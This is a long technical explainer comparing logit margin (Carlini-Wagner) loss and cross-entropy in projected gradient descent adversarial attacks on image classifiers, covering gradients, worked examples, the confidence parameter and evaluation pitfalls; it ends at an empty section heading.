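# Logit margin losses in projected gradient descent attacks

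## What is a logit margin loss, and how did it enter projected gradient descent?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For image classifiers, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers search for such images to measure how robust a classifier is, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD alters the image in many small steps, each intended to increase some measure of the classifier's error, called the attack's loss. Most attacks use cross-entropy, the loss that ordinary training reduces. The main alternative is the logit margin, the gap between the classifier's score for the strongest wrong class and its score for the right one. Carlini and Wagner (2016) popularized the logit margin in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* as part of a different attack,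 and their initials now refer to two procedures with different purposes.

### The classifier, the budget and the update

A classifier with K classes turns an image x into K raw scores z_1, …, z_K, the logits, and predicts the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

Cross-entropy (CE) is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier gives the true class y. It is close to zero when p_y is near 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0.

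A perturbation budget ε limits how much the attacker may change the image. Under the l∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the customary ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each colour value of each pixel may then rise or fall by at most 8 on the usual 0–255 scale, about 3 per cent of the range. The l2 norm instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them.

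Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave PGD the form that most evaluations still follow. The attack starts at a random point inside the budget and repeats one update:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed set. Taking the sign discards the size of the gradient, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by α. The l∞ projection then clips each value to within ε of the original and to the valid pixel range. For l2 budgets, Mądry and colleagues step along the gradient itself and rescale the step to a fixed length, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε. In their 100-step tests they set α to 2.5·ε/100, which lets the attack reach the boundary of the allowed set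 from any starting point and still move along it. Despite its name, the procedure increases the loss, since it performs gradient descent on −L.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the attack. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples, robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness, the share of images for which no adversarial example exists within the budget. When two attacks use the same model, test images and budget, the one that yields lower robust accuracy gives the closer estimate of true robustness.

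### The margin and its sign

The margin at a point x′ is

m(x′) = max_{j≠y} z_j(x′) − z_y(x′)

The rival class is the wrong class with the largest logit, and it can change as the attack changes the image. A correctly classified image has a negative margin, which the attacker wants to raise. Because softmax turns differences of logits into ratios of probabilities, m also equals log(p_rival / p_y). For example, if three classes have logits 5, 3 and 1 and the first is the true class, their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, the margin is −2, and cross-entropy is 0.14. If an attack changes the logits to 3.8, 4.1 and 1, the margin rises to 0.3 and the classifier mislabels the image.

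Ignoring exact ties, the classifier errs at a point exactly when some wrong class has a higher logit than the true class, which means m > 0 there. An adversarial example therefore exists within the budget exactly when the maximum of m over the budget is above zero.

Cross-entropy has no such threshold. After the attack in the example, the true class has probability 0.41 and cross-entropy is 0.88. Suppose the budget also contains a point with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Its cross-entropy is higher, at 0.92, yet the classifier labels it correctly. With ten classes, a cross-entropy below log 2 (0.69) guarantees a correct prediction and one above log 10 (2.30) guarantees an error, but values in between are compatible with either. A perfect maximiser of the margin would therefore determine whether an adversarial example exists, while a perfect maximiser of cross-entropy might miss one.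 Real attacks, however, follow local gradients for a few dozen or a few hundred steps, and even a loss with the right maximum can have gradients that are poor at leading an attack to it.

The sign of the margin varies between papers. Xie and colleagues write it as above and maximise it, as do Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*. The supplement to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) instead minimises the true-class logit minus the largest wrong one, clipped at zero. Targeted attacks, which aim at one chosen wrong class t, use max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t. This has the same form as m, with t in place of y, but the attacker minimises it.

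### Seven objectives for the smallest perturbation

Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that makes a classifier output a chosen target class, rather than working within a fixed budget. They wanted to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and their attacks succeeded every time.

Gradient methods cannot easily handle the condition "the classifier outputs t". Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the condition holds, and minimised a weighted sum over the change δ:

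‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with all pixels in the valid range

The constant c sets how much the attack cares about reaching the target compared with staying close to the original. An earlier attack by Szegedy and colleagues had the same structure, commonly with cross-entropy as the loss term. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f, and the sixth is the source of the margin loss:

f6(x′) = ( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′) )⁺

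The raised plus sign replaces negative values with zero. Once the image has reached the target class, f6 is zero and the optimiser only has to minimise the distance. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) highlights this benefit. The optimiser then moves the image back towards the original until it is just past the decision boundary.

Carlini and Wagner tested each candidate objective on 1,000 random instances. They used 20 rounds of binary search to choose c, and ran 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard gradient optimiser, for each value of c. The table gives their results on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, for randomly drawn target classes, with projected descent used to keep pixels valid. Each mean covers only successful attacks. They found the same ordering of objectives on CIFAR-10.

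| Objective | What it measures | Mean l2 distortion | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | cross-entropy | 4.11 | 100% |
| f2 | gap between probabilities | 15.06 | 74% |
| f3 | smoothed version of f2 | 15.84 | 74% |
| f4 | shortfall of the target's probability below one half | 7.60 | 71% |
| f5 | logarithm of the target's probability | 3.47 | 100% |
| f6 | gap between logits | 3.41 | 100% |
| f7 | smoothed version of f6 | 3.43 | 100% |

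In this experiment, "projected descent" means only that the attack clips each pixel to the valid range after every step, without an ε bound on the size of the perturbation.

Cross-entropy needed perturbations about a fifth larger than f6, the logit gap, did. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer of the seven, though the rows for f2, f3 and f4 seem to contradict this. They attribute its poor performance to the constant c. If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the image never leaves its starting point. If c is too large, the early steps reduce f as fast as possible and ignore distance, so the search ends at a needlessly large perturbation. A fixed c works only if the two terms stay in rough proportion throughout the search.

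Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from clean images to their adversarial versions. The target's logit changed almost linearly along the path, so its probability followed an S-shaped curve, flat at the start and then steep. They measured an average gradient for f1 of 2⁻²⁰ around the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. By their estimate, a constant large enough to start changing the image is a million times too large by the end. The logit gap avoids this problem because its slope hardly changes along the path.

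The comparison is weaker evidence against cross-entropy than it appears. The printed formula for f5, −log(2p_t − 2), takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so it must be a misprint. The most likely intended form, −log(2p_t), differs from the cross-entropy of the target class only by a constant, so it has the same gradient, and f5 came within 2 per cent of f6. The explanation also has a gap. The derivative of −log p_t with respect to the target's logit is p_t − 1, which is close to −1 while the target is still improbable, so this loss does not start out flat. The probability p_t does start out flat, and so does the cross-entropy of the true class when the classifier is almost certain of a correct answer. Untargeted PGD attacks usually maximize this true-class cross-entropy.

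The argument about c doesn't apply to PGD, which has no distance term and so no constant to balance. The attacker fixes the budget beforehand, and the projection enforces it whatever the size of the loss. The update also discards the gradient's magnitude, so multiplying L by a million changes neither the sign step nor the normalised l2 step. A gradient that grows from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻¹ leaves the step length unchanged. Magnitude matters only when the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. If the margin loss helps PGD, it must do so by changing the gradient's direction or by keeping the gradient from rounding to zero.

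### From a penalty to a budget

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a logit margin loss in one of the PGD attacks they ran on their own models. They called it the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss and described the attack as "directly optimizing the difference between correct and incorrect logits". On their CIFAR-10 model, it was slightly weaker than PGD with cross-entropy. The model still classified 46.8 per cent of images correctly after 30 steps with the CW loss, against 45.8 per cent after 20 steps with cross-entropy.

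The change takes a few lines of code. The script *pgd_attack.py*, from a copy of the laboratory's public CIFAR-10 project, has a setting that selects cross-entropy or "cw". The "cw" option computes the logit gap and clips it using the constant 50. This constant is the value of the confidence parameter kappa, which sets how far past the decision boundary the attack keeps pushing the input. Both options use the same loop of gradient, sign step and clipping.

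Another group had developed nearly the same attack without starting from the search for smallest perturbations. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, attacked two-class detectors of malicious PDF files. Their method took unit-length gradient steps on the classifier's score and projected the sample back whenever it exceeded a maximum distance from the original. They rejected the smallest perturbation as a goal because a defender can defeat a sample that barely crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, extended the method to many classes while testing the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot. Their objective is the true class's score minus the best competing score, which is the margin up to sign, and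 the attack minimises it by projected gradient steps under an l2 limit. The scores came from separate classifiers trained on a deep network's features, including linear and kernel support vector machines, rather than from the network's own logits.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, later complained that deep-learning researchers had independently rediscovered projected-gradient attacks. They also argued that security tests shouldn't aim for minimal perturbations, which show how sensitive a model is, because a realistic attacker would use the whole perturbation budget to cause the most confident error possible. On that view, a margin loss fits PGD more naturally than it fits an attack that minimizes the perturbation. The loss is still named after Carlini and Wagner, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) lists it alongside cross-entropy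 as the typical choices for PGD.

### Two procedures under one name

The original attack has one further ingredient, a change of variables. In the l2 version Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for every w, and let Adam adjust w freely. No clipping is necessary. Put beside PGD, the differences are these:

| | Original Carlini-Wagner attack (l2) | PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss |
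|---|---|---|
| Question | How small a change is enough? | Is a change within ε enough? |
| Objective | distance plus c times the clipped margin, minimised | margin, often clipped, maximised |
| Search | Adam on w, with binary search over c | sign or normalised steps, with projection |
| Settings to look for | initial c, binary-search steps, learning rate | ε, step size α, steps, restarts |
| Usual result | mean distance | robust accuracy at ε |

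The original C&W attack and PGD with the CW loss are both in current use, and many papers call both "CW" or "C&W". The quickest way to tell them apart is by the listed settings. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) gives nine binary-search steps, 1,000 optimisation steps and an initial constant of 1, and reports its C&W results as mean l2 distances, all of which identify the original attack. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) plots success rate and distance against c, which also identifies the original attack. By contrast, *MemLoss* (2025) describes "PGD with CW loss" at ε = 8/255 for 40 steps. Some papers use unambiguous labels: *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) uses "PGD-cw", Xu and colleagues use "PGDCW", and Xie and colleagues use PGD with the subscript "mg", for margin.

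The distinction also matters when using software. The code that Carlini (2016) released runs the original attack, and so does the CW function in the library adversarial-attacks-pytorch. That function minimizes the squared l2 distance plus c times a margin term, so someone who calls it expecting a PGD variant will get perturbations whose size depends on the search, with no preset limit.

The formula printed in a paper can also differ from the attack used in its experiments. An appendix to *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) first gives Carlini and Wagner's original problem, including the distance term and c, but then explains that the experiments used PGD with the margin in place of cross-entropy. The tables label this attack C&W∞, and the reported settings are 30 PGD steps and a budget of 0.031 or 8/255. The label alone would be ambiguous, because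 Carlini and Wagner also built a minimum-distance attack for the l∞ norm.

When a paper gives no settings, readers can usually tell which attack was used from the form of the result. The original attack, run without a budget, can nearly always succeed eventually, so a success rate near 100 per cent is not very informative without the perturbation distance. A percentage within a few points of the PGD result at the same ε almost certainly comes from PGD with the margin loss. However, an evaluator can also get a robust accuracy from the original attack by counting the images whose smallest perturbation exceeds ε.

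Mean distance and robust accuracy are not interchangeable. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* compares a prototype-based classifier with and without a penalty that discourages the network from magnifying small input changes. On CIFAR-10, the original attack needed a mean l2 distance of 0.194 for both versions, but the version with the penalty was more robust under l∞ PGD.

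## How does the attack move differently under the margin loss and under cross-entropy?

PGD discards the gradient's length, so apart from rounding errors, two losses lead to different attacks only if their gradients point in different directions. The gradients of cross-entropy and the margin loss usually point in different directions, because cross-entropy depends on every wrong class and the margin loss depends on only one at a time.

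### The two gradients

In terms of the logits, cross-entropy is

CE = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Its derivative is p_j with respect to a wrong class's logit and p_y − 1 with respect to the true class's logit. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, in the form that Croce and Hein (2020) use in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*:

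∇CE = Σ_{j≠y} p_j ∇z_j − (1 − p_y) ∇z_y

The wrong-class probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, so the last term splits into one piece for each wrong class:

∇CE = Σ_{j≠y} p_j (∇z_j − ∇z_y)

The margin involves only the true class and the rival class k, so its gradient is

∇m = ∇z_k − ∇z_y

Each difference ∇z_j − ∇z_y is the direction in which the logit of class j increases fastest relative to that of the true class y. A margin step follows this direction for the rival class only, while a cross-entropy step follows a weighted sum of the directions for all the wrong classes.

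Taking out a common factor shows what determines the direction of that sum:

∇CE = (1 − p_y) Σ_{j≠y} q_j (∇z_j − ∇z_y), where q_j = p_j / (1 − p_y)

Here q_j is class j's share of the total wrong-class probability. The shares depend only on the wrong classes' logits, since z_y cancels out. If z_y rises with everything else fixed, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks but keeps its direction. That direction differs from the margin gradient's only to the extent that wrong classes other than the rival hold some of the probability. With ten classes, a rival whose logit exceeds every other wrong logit by 5 has a share of at least 94 per cent, and the two gradients will usually be close. If all nine wrong logits are nearly equal, the rival's share is about 11 per cent, and the other eight classes largely determine the cross-entropy step.

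Xie and colleagues see advantages in both losses. They say the weighted sum in the cross-entropy gradient gives the attack several directions to explore but makes it hard to concentrate on one. They also point out that the margin loss is the sum of two cross-entropy objectives, −log p_y and log p_k. A margin step therefore pushes the true class down, as an ordinary cross-entropy attack does, and pushes the rival up, as an attack targeted at the rival would.

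### With two classes the steps coincide

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, rearrange the cross-entropy gradient so that the margin gradient appears in it explicitly. For a correctly classified image, with the wrong classes ranked by logit as k, then a, then b and so on, it becomes

∇CE = (1 − p_y) ∇(z_k − z_y) + (1 − p_y − p_k) ∇(z_a − z_k) + (1 − p_y − p_k − p_a) ∇(z_b − z_a) + …

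The first term is the margin gradient times a positive number. Every later term compares two wrong classes with each other.

With two classes, the later terms vanish and ∇CE = (1 − p_y) ∇m. The gradients point in the same direction, so sign steps and normalised l2 steps are identical, and two attacks that start from the same point produce the same sequence of images. The same holds for Auto-PGD (APGD), Croce and Hein's version of PGD, which adds momentum and adjusts the step size automatically. APGD halves the step when too few recent steps have raised the loss or when the best value so far has stopped improving. These conditions depend only on which of two images has the higher loss, and with two classes both losses rank images in the same order.

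The equivalence fails in two cases. First, 1 − p_y can be so small that floating-point rounding distorts the cross-entropy gradient or sets it to zero, which is the problem Yu and colleagues study. Second, some optimisers take steps that depend on the gradient's length. One is Adam, which *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) recommends as a starting point. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of earlier ones. This cancels a constant factor, but 1 − p_y grows as the attack makes progress, so Adam's steps under the two losses differ somewhat even with two classes.

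### Cross-entropy as a smoothed margin

With more than two classes, cross-entropy is still a function of something close to the margin. Dividing the softmax through by exp(z_y) gives

CE = log(1 + exp(s)), where s = log Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j) − z_y

Cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(s)), the softplus of s. Here s is the margin with the largest wrong logit replaced by a log-sum-exp over the wrong logits, a smooth substitute for the maximum. Softplus always increases, so apart from rounding, an attack that maximises cross-entropy also maximises s.

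The gap between s and the true margin depends only on the rival's share of the wrong-class probability:

s = m + log(1/q_k)

The rival has the largest share among the K − 1 wrong classes, so q_k is at least 1/(K − 1), and s exceeds m by between zero and log(K − 1). The upper limit is 2.20 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. The attack can therefore increase cross-entropy either by raising the margin or by making the wrong classes' shares more equal. Equalizing the shares adds to the loss without bringing the image closer to an error.

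The same formulas explain why every error has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, because if the classifier errs, then m is at least zero, and so is s. A loss above log 2 doesn't guarantee an error, though, since evening out the logits of the wrong classes can raise the loss past log 2 without causing one. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes the same objection in terms of probabilities, that cross-entropy depends only on p_y and not on how the remaining probability is divided.

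*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) builds a general argument on this asymmetry. Cross-entropy, once divided by log 2 so that every error has a loss of at least 1, is an upper bound on the classification error. Minimising the bound in training forces the error down, but an attacker who maximises it may raise the bound while the error stays at zero. The paper compares two cases. In the first, the probabilities are nearly uniform and the true class is slightly ahead, so the input is classified correctly even though, with a thousand classes, the cross-entropy is about 6.9. In the second, one wrong class narrowly beats the true class and the rest have probability zero, so the input is misclassified with a cross-entropy of about 0.7.

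They also construct a small linear model in which even perfectly maximising cross-entropy fails to cause an error. The input is (x_1, x_2), the logits are (−x_2, −x_1, x_1), and class 1 is the true class. At the starting point (0, −1) the logits are (1, 0, 0), and the attacker may move the input by an l2 distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest after the move (0, 0.8), where the logits are (0.2, 0, 0) and the prediction is still correct. The move (0.57, 0.57) does cause an error, with logits of about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), but its cross-entropy is 0.92, compared with 0.97 for the failed move.

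Random restarts don't change where the cross-entropy attack ends up, since (0, 0.8) is the only local maximum, but they can change whether the attack is reported as a success. From a start displaced by (0.5, 0), small cross-entropy steps pass through the region where the classifier errs and then leave it as the loss continues to rise. The version of PGD that Gowal and colleagues describe keeps any misclassified image found along the way, so it would report a success. APGD, as published by Croce and Hein, returns the image with the highest loss, so it would report a failure.

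Robey and colleagues also propose a smoothed margin, (1/μ) log Σ_{j≠y} exp(μ(z_j − z_y)), where the constant μ controls the smoothing. It is an upper bound on the margin, although they describe it as a lower bound, because a log-sum-exp is never smaller than the largest of its terms. It exceeds the margin by at most log(K − 1)/μ. If all the classes share one perturbation, setting μ to 1 gives exactly s, the quantity that a cross-entropy attack maximises. A large μ brings the smoothed version close to the margin but makes the gradient change more abruptly.

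### Where two rivals tie

The margin's gradient changes most sharply where two wrong classes a and b tie for the largest wrong logit. The margin is continuous there but has a kink. Its gradient is ∇z_a − ∇z_y on one side and ∇z_b − ∇z_y on the other, with no single gradient at the tie. Cross-entropy has no such kink, because the two classes' weights in its gradient change gradually and are equal at the tie.

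A step on the margin loss can change which wrong class has the highest logit, and the next step then tries to raise that class's logit instead. If raising one logit lowers the other, the attack may alternate between the two classes and make little progress. Gao and colleagues raise a related objection to the maximum in the margin loss. Each step uses only one wrong class, although another might have led to a stronger adversarial example.

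In Robey and colleagues' linear model, the attack starts at a kink in the margin loss because classes 2 and 3 both have a logit of 0. The margin gradient is (−1, 1) for class 2 and (1, 1) for class 3. If the software breaks the tie by picking one class, the attack moves diagonally and succeeds. If it splits the gradient evenly between the tied classes, the result is (0, 1), which is also the cross-entropy direction. The attack then moves along the line where the two classes tie and stops at (0, 0.8), failing as before. Exact ties are rare in real networks, and a random start almost always breaks them. Robey and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking each wrong class separately.

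### A worked example with three classes

In Robey and colleagues' model, the input with the highest cross-entropy isn't an adversarial example. A cross-entropy attack can also fail when that input is adversarial, because the attack's steps lead elsewhere. For example, a linear model might take two pixels as input, each of which the attacker may change by up to 1 in either direction. The logits start at (2, 1, 0.8), and class 1 is the true class. The class 1 logit doesn't depend on the pixels, so its gradient is zero. The gradient is (1, −0.5) for the class 2 logit and (−0.2, 1) for the class 3 logit.

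Class 2 is the rival, so the margin gradient is (1, −0.5). Its signs are plus and minus, so the attack raises the first pixel and lowers the second. This increases class 2's logit and reduces class 3's, so class 2 remains the rival and the direction never changes. The attack reaches the corner (1, −1) and succeeds.

For cross-entropy, the wrong-class shares at the start are 0.55 for class 2 and 0.45 for class 3. The weighted sum is

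0.55 · (1, −0.5) + 0.45 · (−0.2, 1) = (0.46, 0.18)

Both signs are positive, so the attack raises both pixels. Class 3 gains faster than class 2 along this path, which makes the gradient on the second pixel more positive. The attack ends at (1, 1), where both signs are still positive but the box prevents further movement.

| | Start | After margin steps | After cross-entropy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
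| Pixel changes | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Logits | (2, 1, 0.8) | (2, 2.5, −0.4) | (2, 1.5, 1.6) |
| Margin m | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Smoothed margin s | −0.40 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| Prediction | correct | wrong | correct |

The cross-entropy steps brought both wrong classes to within half a logit of the true class, but neither overtook it. Using only the sign of each gradient made the steps under the two losses differ more. The gradients are only about 47 degrees apart at the start, and the second entry of the cross-entropy gradient is small. But taking the sign turns that entry into a full-size step along its coordinate, in the opposite direction to the margin step.

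Cross-entropy reaches its highest value in the square, 1.01, at the adversarial corner (1, −1). The cross-entropy attack stopped at a corner where the loss is 0.82. Gowal and colleagues explain that an attack can miss the maximum because, for a linear model, both losses are convex functions of the input. A convex function can have several separate peaks along the edge of the allowed set, and the starting point determines which one the attack climbs. From a uniformly random starting point in the square, the margin steps reach (1, −1) about 57 per cent of the time and the cross-entropy steps about 34 per cent. From the remaining starts, the margin steps go to (−1, 1), where classes 1 and 3 tie exactly.

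Which loss has the advantage depends on the numbers chosen. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) gives a similar three-class linear example in which the attack gets stuck under the margin loss but succeeds under cross-entropy.

### High loss without an error in real networks

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, document the same effect in a trained network. They compare two perturbed versions of one image, both within the budget of 8/255, and only the version with the lower cross-entropy fools the classifier. They print all ten logits for each version, so the identity s = m + log(1/q_k) can account for the whole difference. The pair first appeared in *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025), which uses CIFAR-10.

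| | Failed version | Successful version |
|---|---|---|
| True class: logit and probability | 1.438 (30.25%) | 2.864 (34.74%) |
| Rival: logit and probability | 1.036 (20.24%) | 3.367 (57.45%) |
| Margin m | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| Rival's share of wrong-class probability, q_k | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Addition from spreading, log(1/q_k) | 1.24 | 0.13 |
| Smoothed margin s | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |

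The failed version is 0.9 worse on the margin but gains 1.1 more from the spread of probability over the wrong classes. Three wrong classes besides the rival each have between 8 and 10 per cent of the probability in the failed version, while none has more than 1.4 per cent in the successful version.

Liu and colleagues call the failed version a "high-loss non-adversarial example". To illustrate the cause, they add random perturbations to six images and map how the probabilities change. For three of the images, the region where the true class's probability is lowest coincides with the region where its lead over the most probable wrong class is smallest. For the other three, the two regions are separate, though six images are too few to tell how common this mismatch is.

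Liu and colleagues adversarially trained six networks on CIFAR-10 and looked for images on which PGD with cross-entropy failed but another attack succeeded. They give figures for three of the networks. With C&W as the other attack, they found 190 such images for a ResNet-18, 192 for a GoogLeNet and 202 for a VGG-19. On these images, the cross-entropy was about 0.1 higher on average for PGD's failed attempts than for C&W's successful ones. Comparisons with two further attacks, FAB and Jitter, gave between 173 and 215 images per network, and the failed attempts again had a higher average loss. Liu and colleagues put the overall rate of such cases at 1.5 to 3 per cent. Their own attack, designed to avoid these high-loss failures, failed on only 16 to 20 of the images in each C&W comparison.

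These counts are less direct evidence about the two losses than they seem. Liu and colleagues describe C&W as minimising the perturbation and say they constrained it to the budget in the same way as PGD. Their C&W therefore seems to be a version of the original Carlini-Wagner attack, which differs from PGD in more than its loss. The loss gaps are also averages, so PGD may have failed to reach a high loss on some of the counted images.

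Cross-entropy can also succeed on some images where the margin loss fails. In a separate test on a ResNet-34, with 500 iterations per attack, PGD with cross-entropy and C&W both succeeded on 54.71 per cent of the images. C&W alone succeeded on another 1.57 per cent, and PGD alone on another 1.84 per cent. Cross-entropy was therefore not the weaker attack overall on that network, despite its failures. The large overlap fits Gowal and colleagues' remark that the two losses are closely related and tend to perform equally well on most models.

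## What do the confidence parameter and the hinge do during the attack?

The gradients compared so far are those of the unclipped margin m. Most implementations clip the margin so that the loss stops rising once the attack has succeeded by a chosen amount. This clipping is called the hinge, and the chosen amount is the confidence parameter κ (kappa).

### From the targeted form to the one PGD increases

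For a target class t, Carlini and Wagner minimise

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

This loss is Carlini and Wagner's logit-gap objective f6 with the floor lowered from zero to −κ, so it keeps falling as the target's logit lead grows, until the lead reaches κ. They set κ to 0 in their main experiments, which gives f6 itself.

An untargeted attacker wants any wrong class to lead the true one. The amount still missing is z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j, which is −m, so the attacker minimises max(−m, −κ). This is the same as maximising min(m, κ), and subtracting the constant κ gives the form that PGD usually increases:

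L = min(m − κ, 0)

The gradient of L is ∇m while m is below κ and zero once m is above it. L has a kink at m = κ, where the software uses one of these two values as the gradient.

In the original attack, only the distance term moves the image once f stops changing. PGD has no such term, so the image stops moving when the hinge sets the gradient to zero.

### Three runs on a linear model

Suppose the budget is 8 of the 255 pixel levels and each sign step moves every pixel value by 0.8 of a level. The margin is linear and rises by 1 when every pixel value moves one level in the direction of the gradient's sign. The attack starts from the original image, where the margin is −2.1, and takes 20 steps.

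| | κ = 0 | κ = 5 | κ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the start | −2.1 | −7.1 | −52.1 |
| First misclassified image | step 3 | step 3 | step 3 |
| Image stops moving after | step 3 | step 9 | step 10 |
| What stops it | hinge | hinge | edge of the budget |
| Final margin | 0.3 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Final loss | 0 | 0 | −44.1 |
| Margin after rounding to whole levels | −0.1 | 4.9 | 5.9 |

With κ = 0 the gradient is zero after the third step, and so is its sign, so the other 17 steps change nothing. With κ = 5 the attack continues for six more steps. With κ = 50 the hinge never clips the margin, so the run is identical to one with the unclipped margin. The gradient stays the same throughout, but from step 11 on the projection undoes every move.

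Momentum can keep the image moving after the hinge has set the gradient to zero. Some versions of PGD add up past gradients and step along the sign of the sum. A zero gradient doesn't change that sign, so the attack keeps taking full steps in the old direction until it reaches the edge of the budget. In the linear example, the run with κ = 0 would then end at a margin of 5.9. In a real network, the right direction changes as the image changes, and steps in an outdated direction can carry the image back to where the classifier is correct. The margin is then below κ again, and the gradient is no longer zero.

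Croce and Hein's APGD uses milder momentum, which carries over a quarter of the previous displacement. If its step size stayed at 0.8, the moves after the hinge would shrink to a quarter of a step, then a sixteenth, and so on. Together they would add a third of a step and raise the final margin from 0.3 to about 0.6.

Under an l2 budget, the attack divides the gradient by its length before each step. Past the hinge the gradient is zero, so the attack divides zero by zero and gets NaN (not a number), which then spreads to every pixel and every logit. The usual guard is to add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the step zero. The l2 version of PGD in Torchattacks (adversarial-attacks-pytorch) has a parameter for this constant, with a default of 10⁻¹⁰. That version uses cross-entropy, whose gradient reaches zero only through rounding, but with a clipped margin a zero gradient is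 the normal result of success. Anyone who swaps the loss in l2 code should therefore check for the guard first.

### When kappa changes the count

Until the attack produces its first misclassified image, m is negative and the gradient is ∇m for every κ ≥ 0. Runs that start from the same point but use different values of κ therefore produce the same images up to that moment, as the table's second row shows. If the evaluator counts an image as broken when any point along the path fools a deterministic classifier, κ cannot change the count.

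*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) finds that many attacks return the last point of the path even when that point is not adversarial but an earlier one was. The paper calls this a "silent success" and recommends wrapping the attack in a function that keeps the best point found. The CIFAR-10 script *pgd_attack.py* has no such wrapper and returns the last point.

In code of this kind, with κ = 0 and plain sign steps, the image stops moving at its first success, so the final image is adversarial whenever any earlier one was. With κ = 50, the image keeps moving after its first success. Further steps usually raise the margin, but a fixed-size step can overshoot, or a different class can become the top rival, and the classifier may get the final image right. From the same starting points, κ = 0 should therefore succeed on at least as many images as κ = 50.

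In 2017 Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained MNIST model using 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The model kept 94.0 per cent accuracy with κ = 0 and 93.9 per cent with κ = 50. The gap is about 10 of the 10,000 test images and runs against the latch argument, so random starting points are the most likely cause. They published no such comparison for CIFAR-10. Starting points matter much more than κ on such models. In Mądry, Makelov and colleagues' *mnist challenge* (2017), a public contest to attack a similar model, 100 steps with the CW loss left 93.04 per cent accuracy from one random start and 89.71 per cent from 50 random starts.

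κ matters more when a defence adds noise to the image or resizes it at random before classifying it, because the margin then differs from one evaluation to the next. Suppose this variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 logit. An image with an average margin of 0.3 is then classified correctly again in 38 per cent of evaluations, and one with an average margin of 5.1 in fewer than one in a million. Counting any success along the path is misleading here, because one lucky draw is enough. Lucky draws also interfere with the attack itself. With κ = 0, the hinge gives a zero gradient whenever the margin happens to be positive, and the attack wastes that step.

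Rounding is another reason to want a larger margin. Attacks treat pixel values as continuous, but image files store them as whole levels from 0 to 255. In the linear example, the run with κ = 0 stopped with every pixel value 2.4 levels from the original. Rounding reduces this to 2 levels and the margin to −0.1, so the saved image is no longer adversarial. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding slightly weakened their attacks because their perturbations were so small. They fixed this with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time, which never failed. For PGD, using a larger κ is simpler. PGD can also avoid fractional values by starting from the original image and taking whole-level steps, but a random start usually reintroduces them.

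### Transfer to another model

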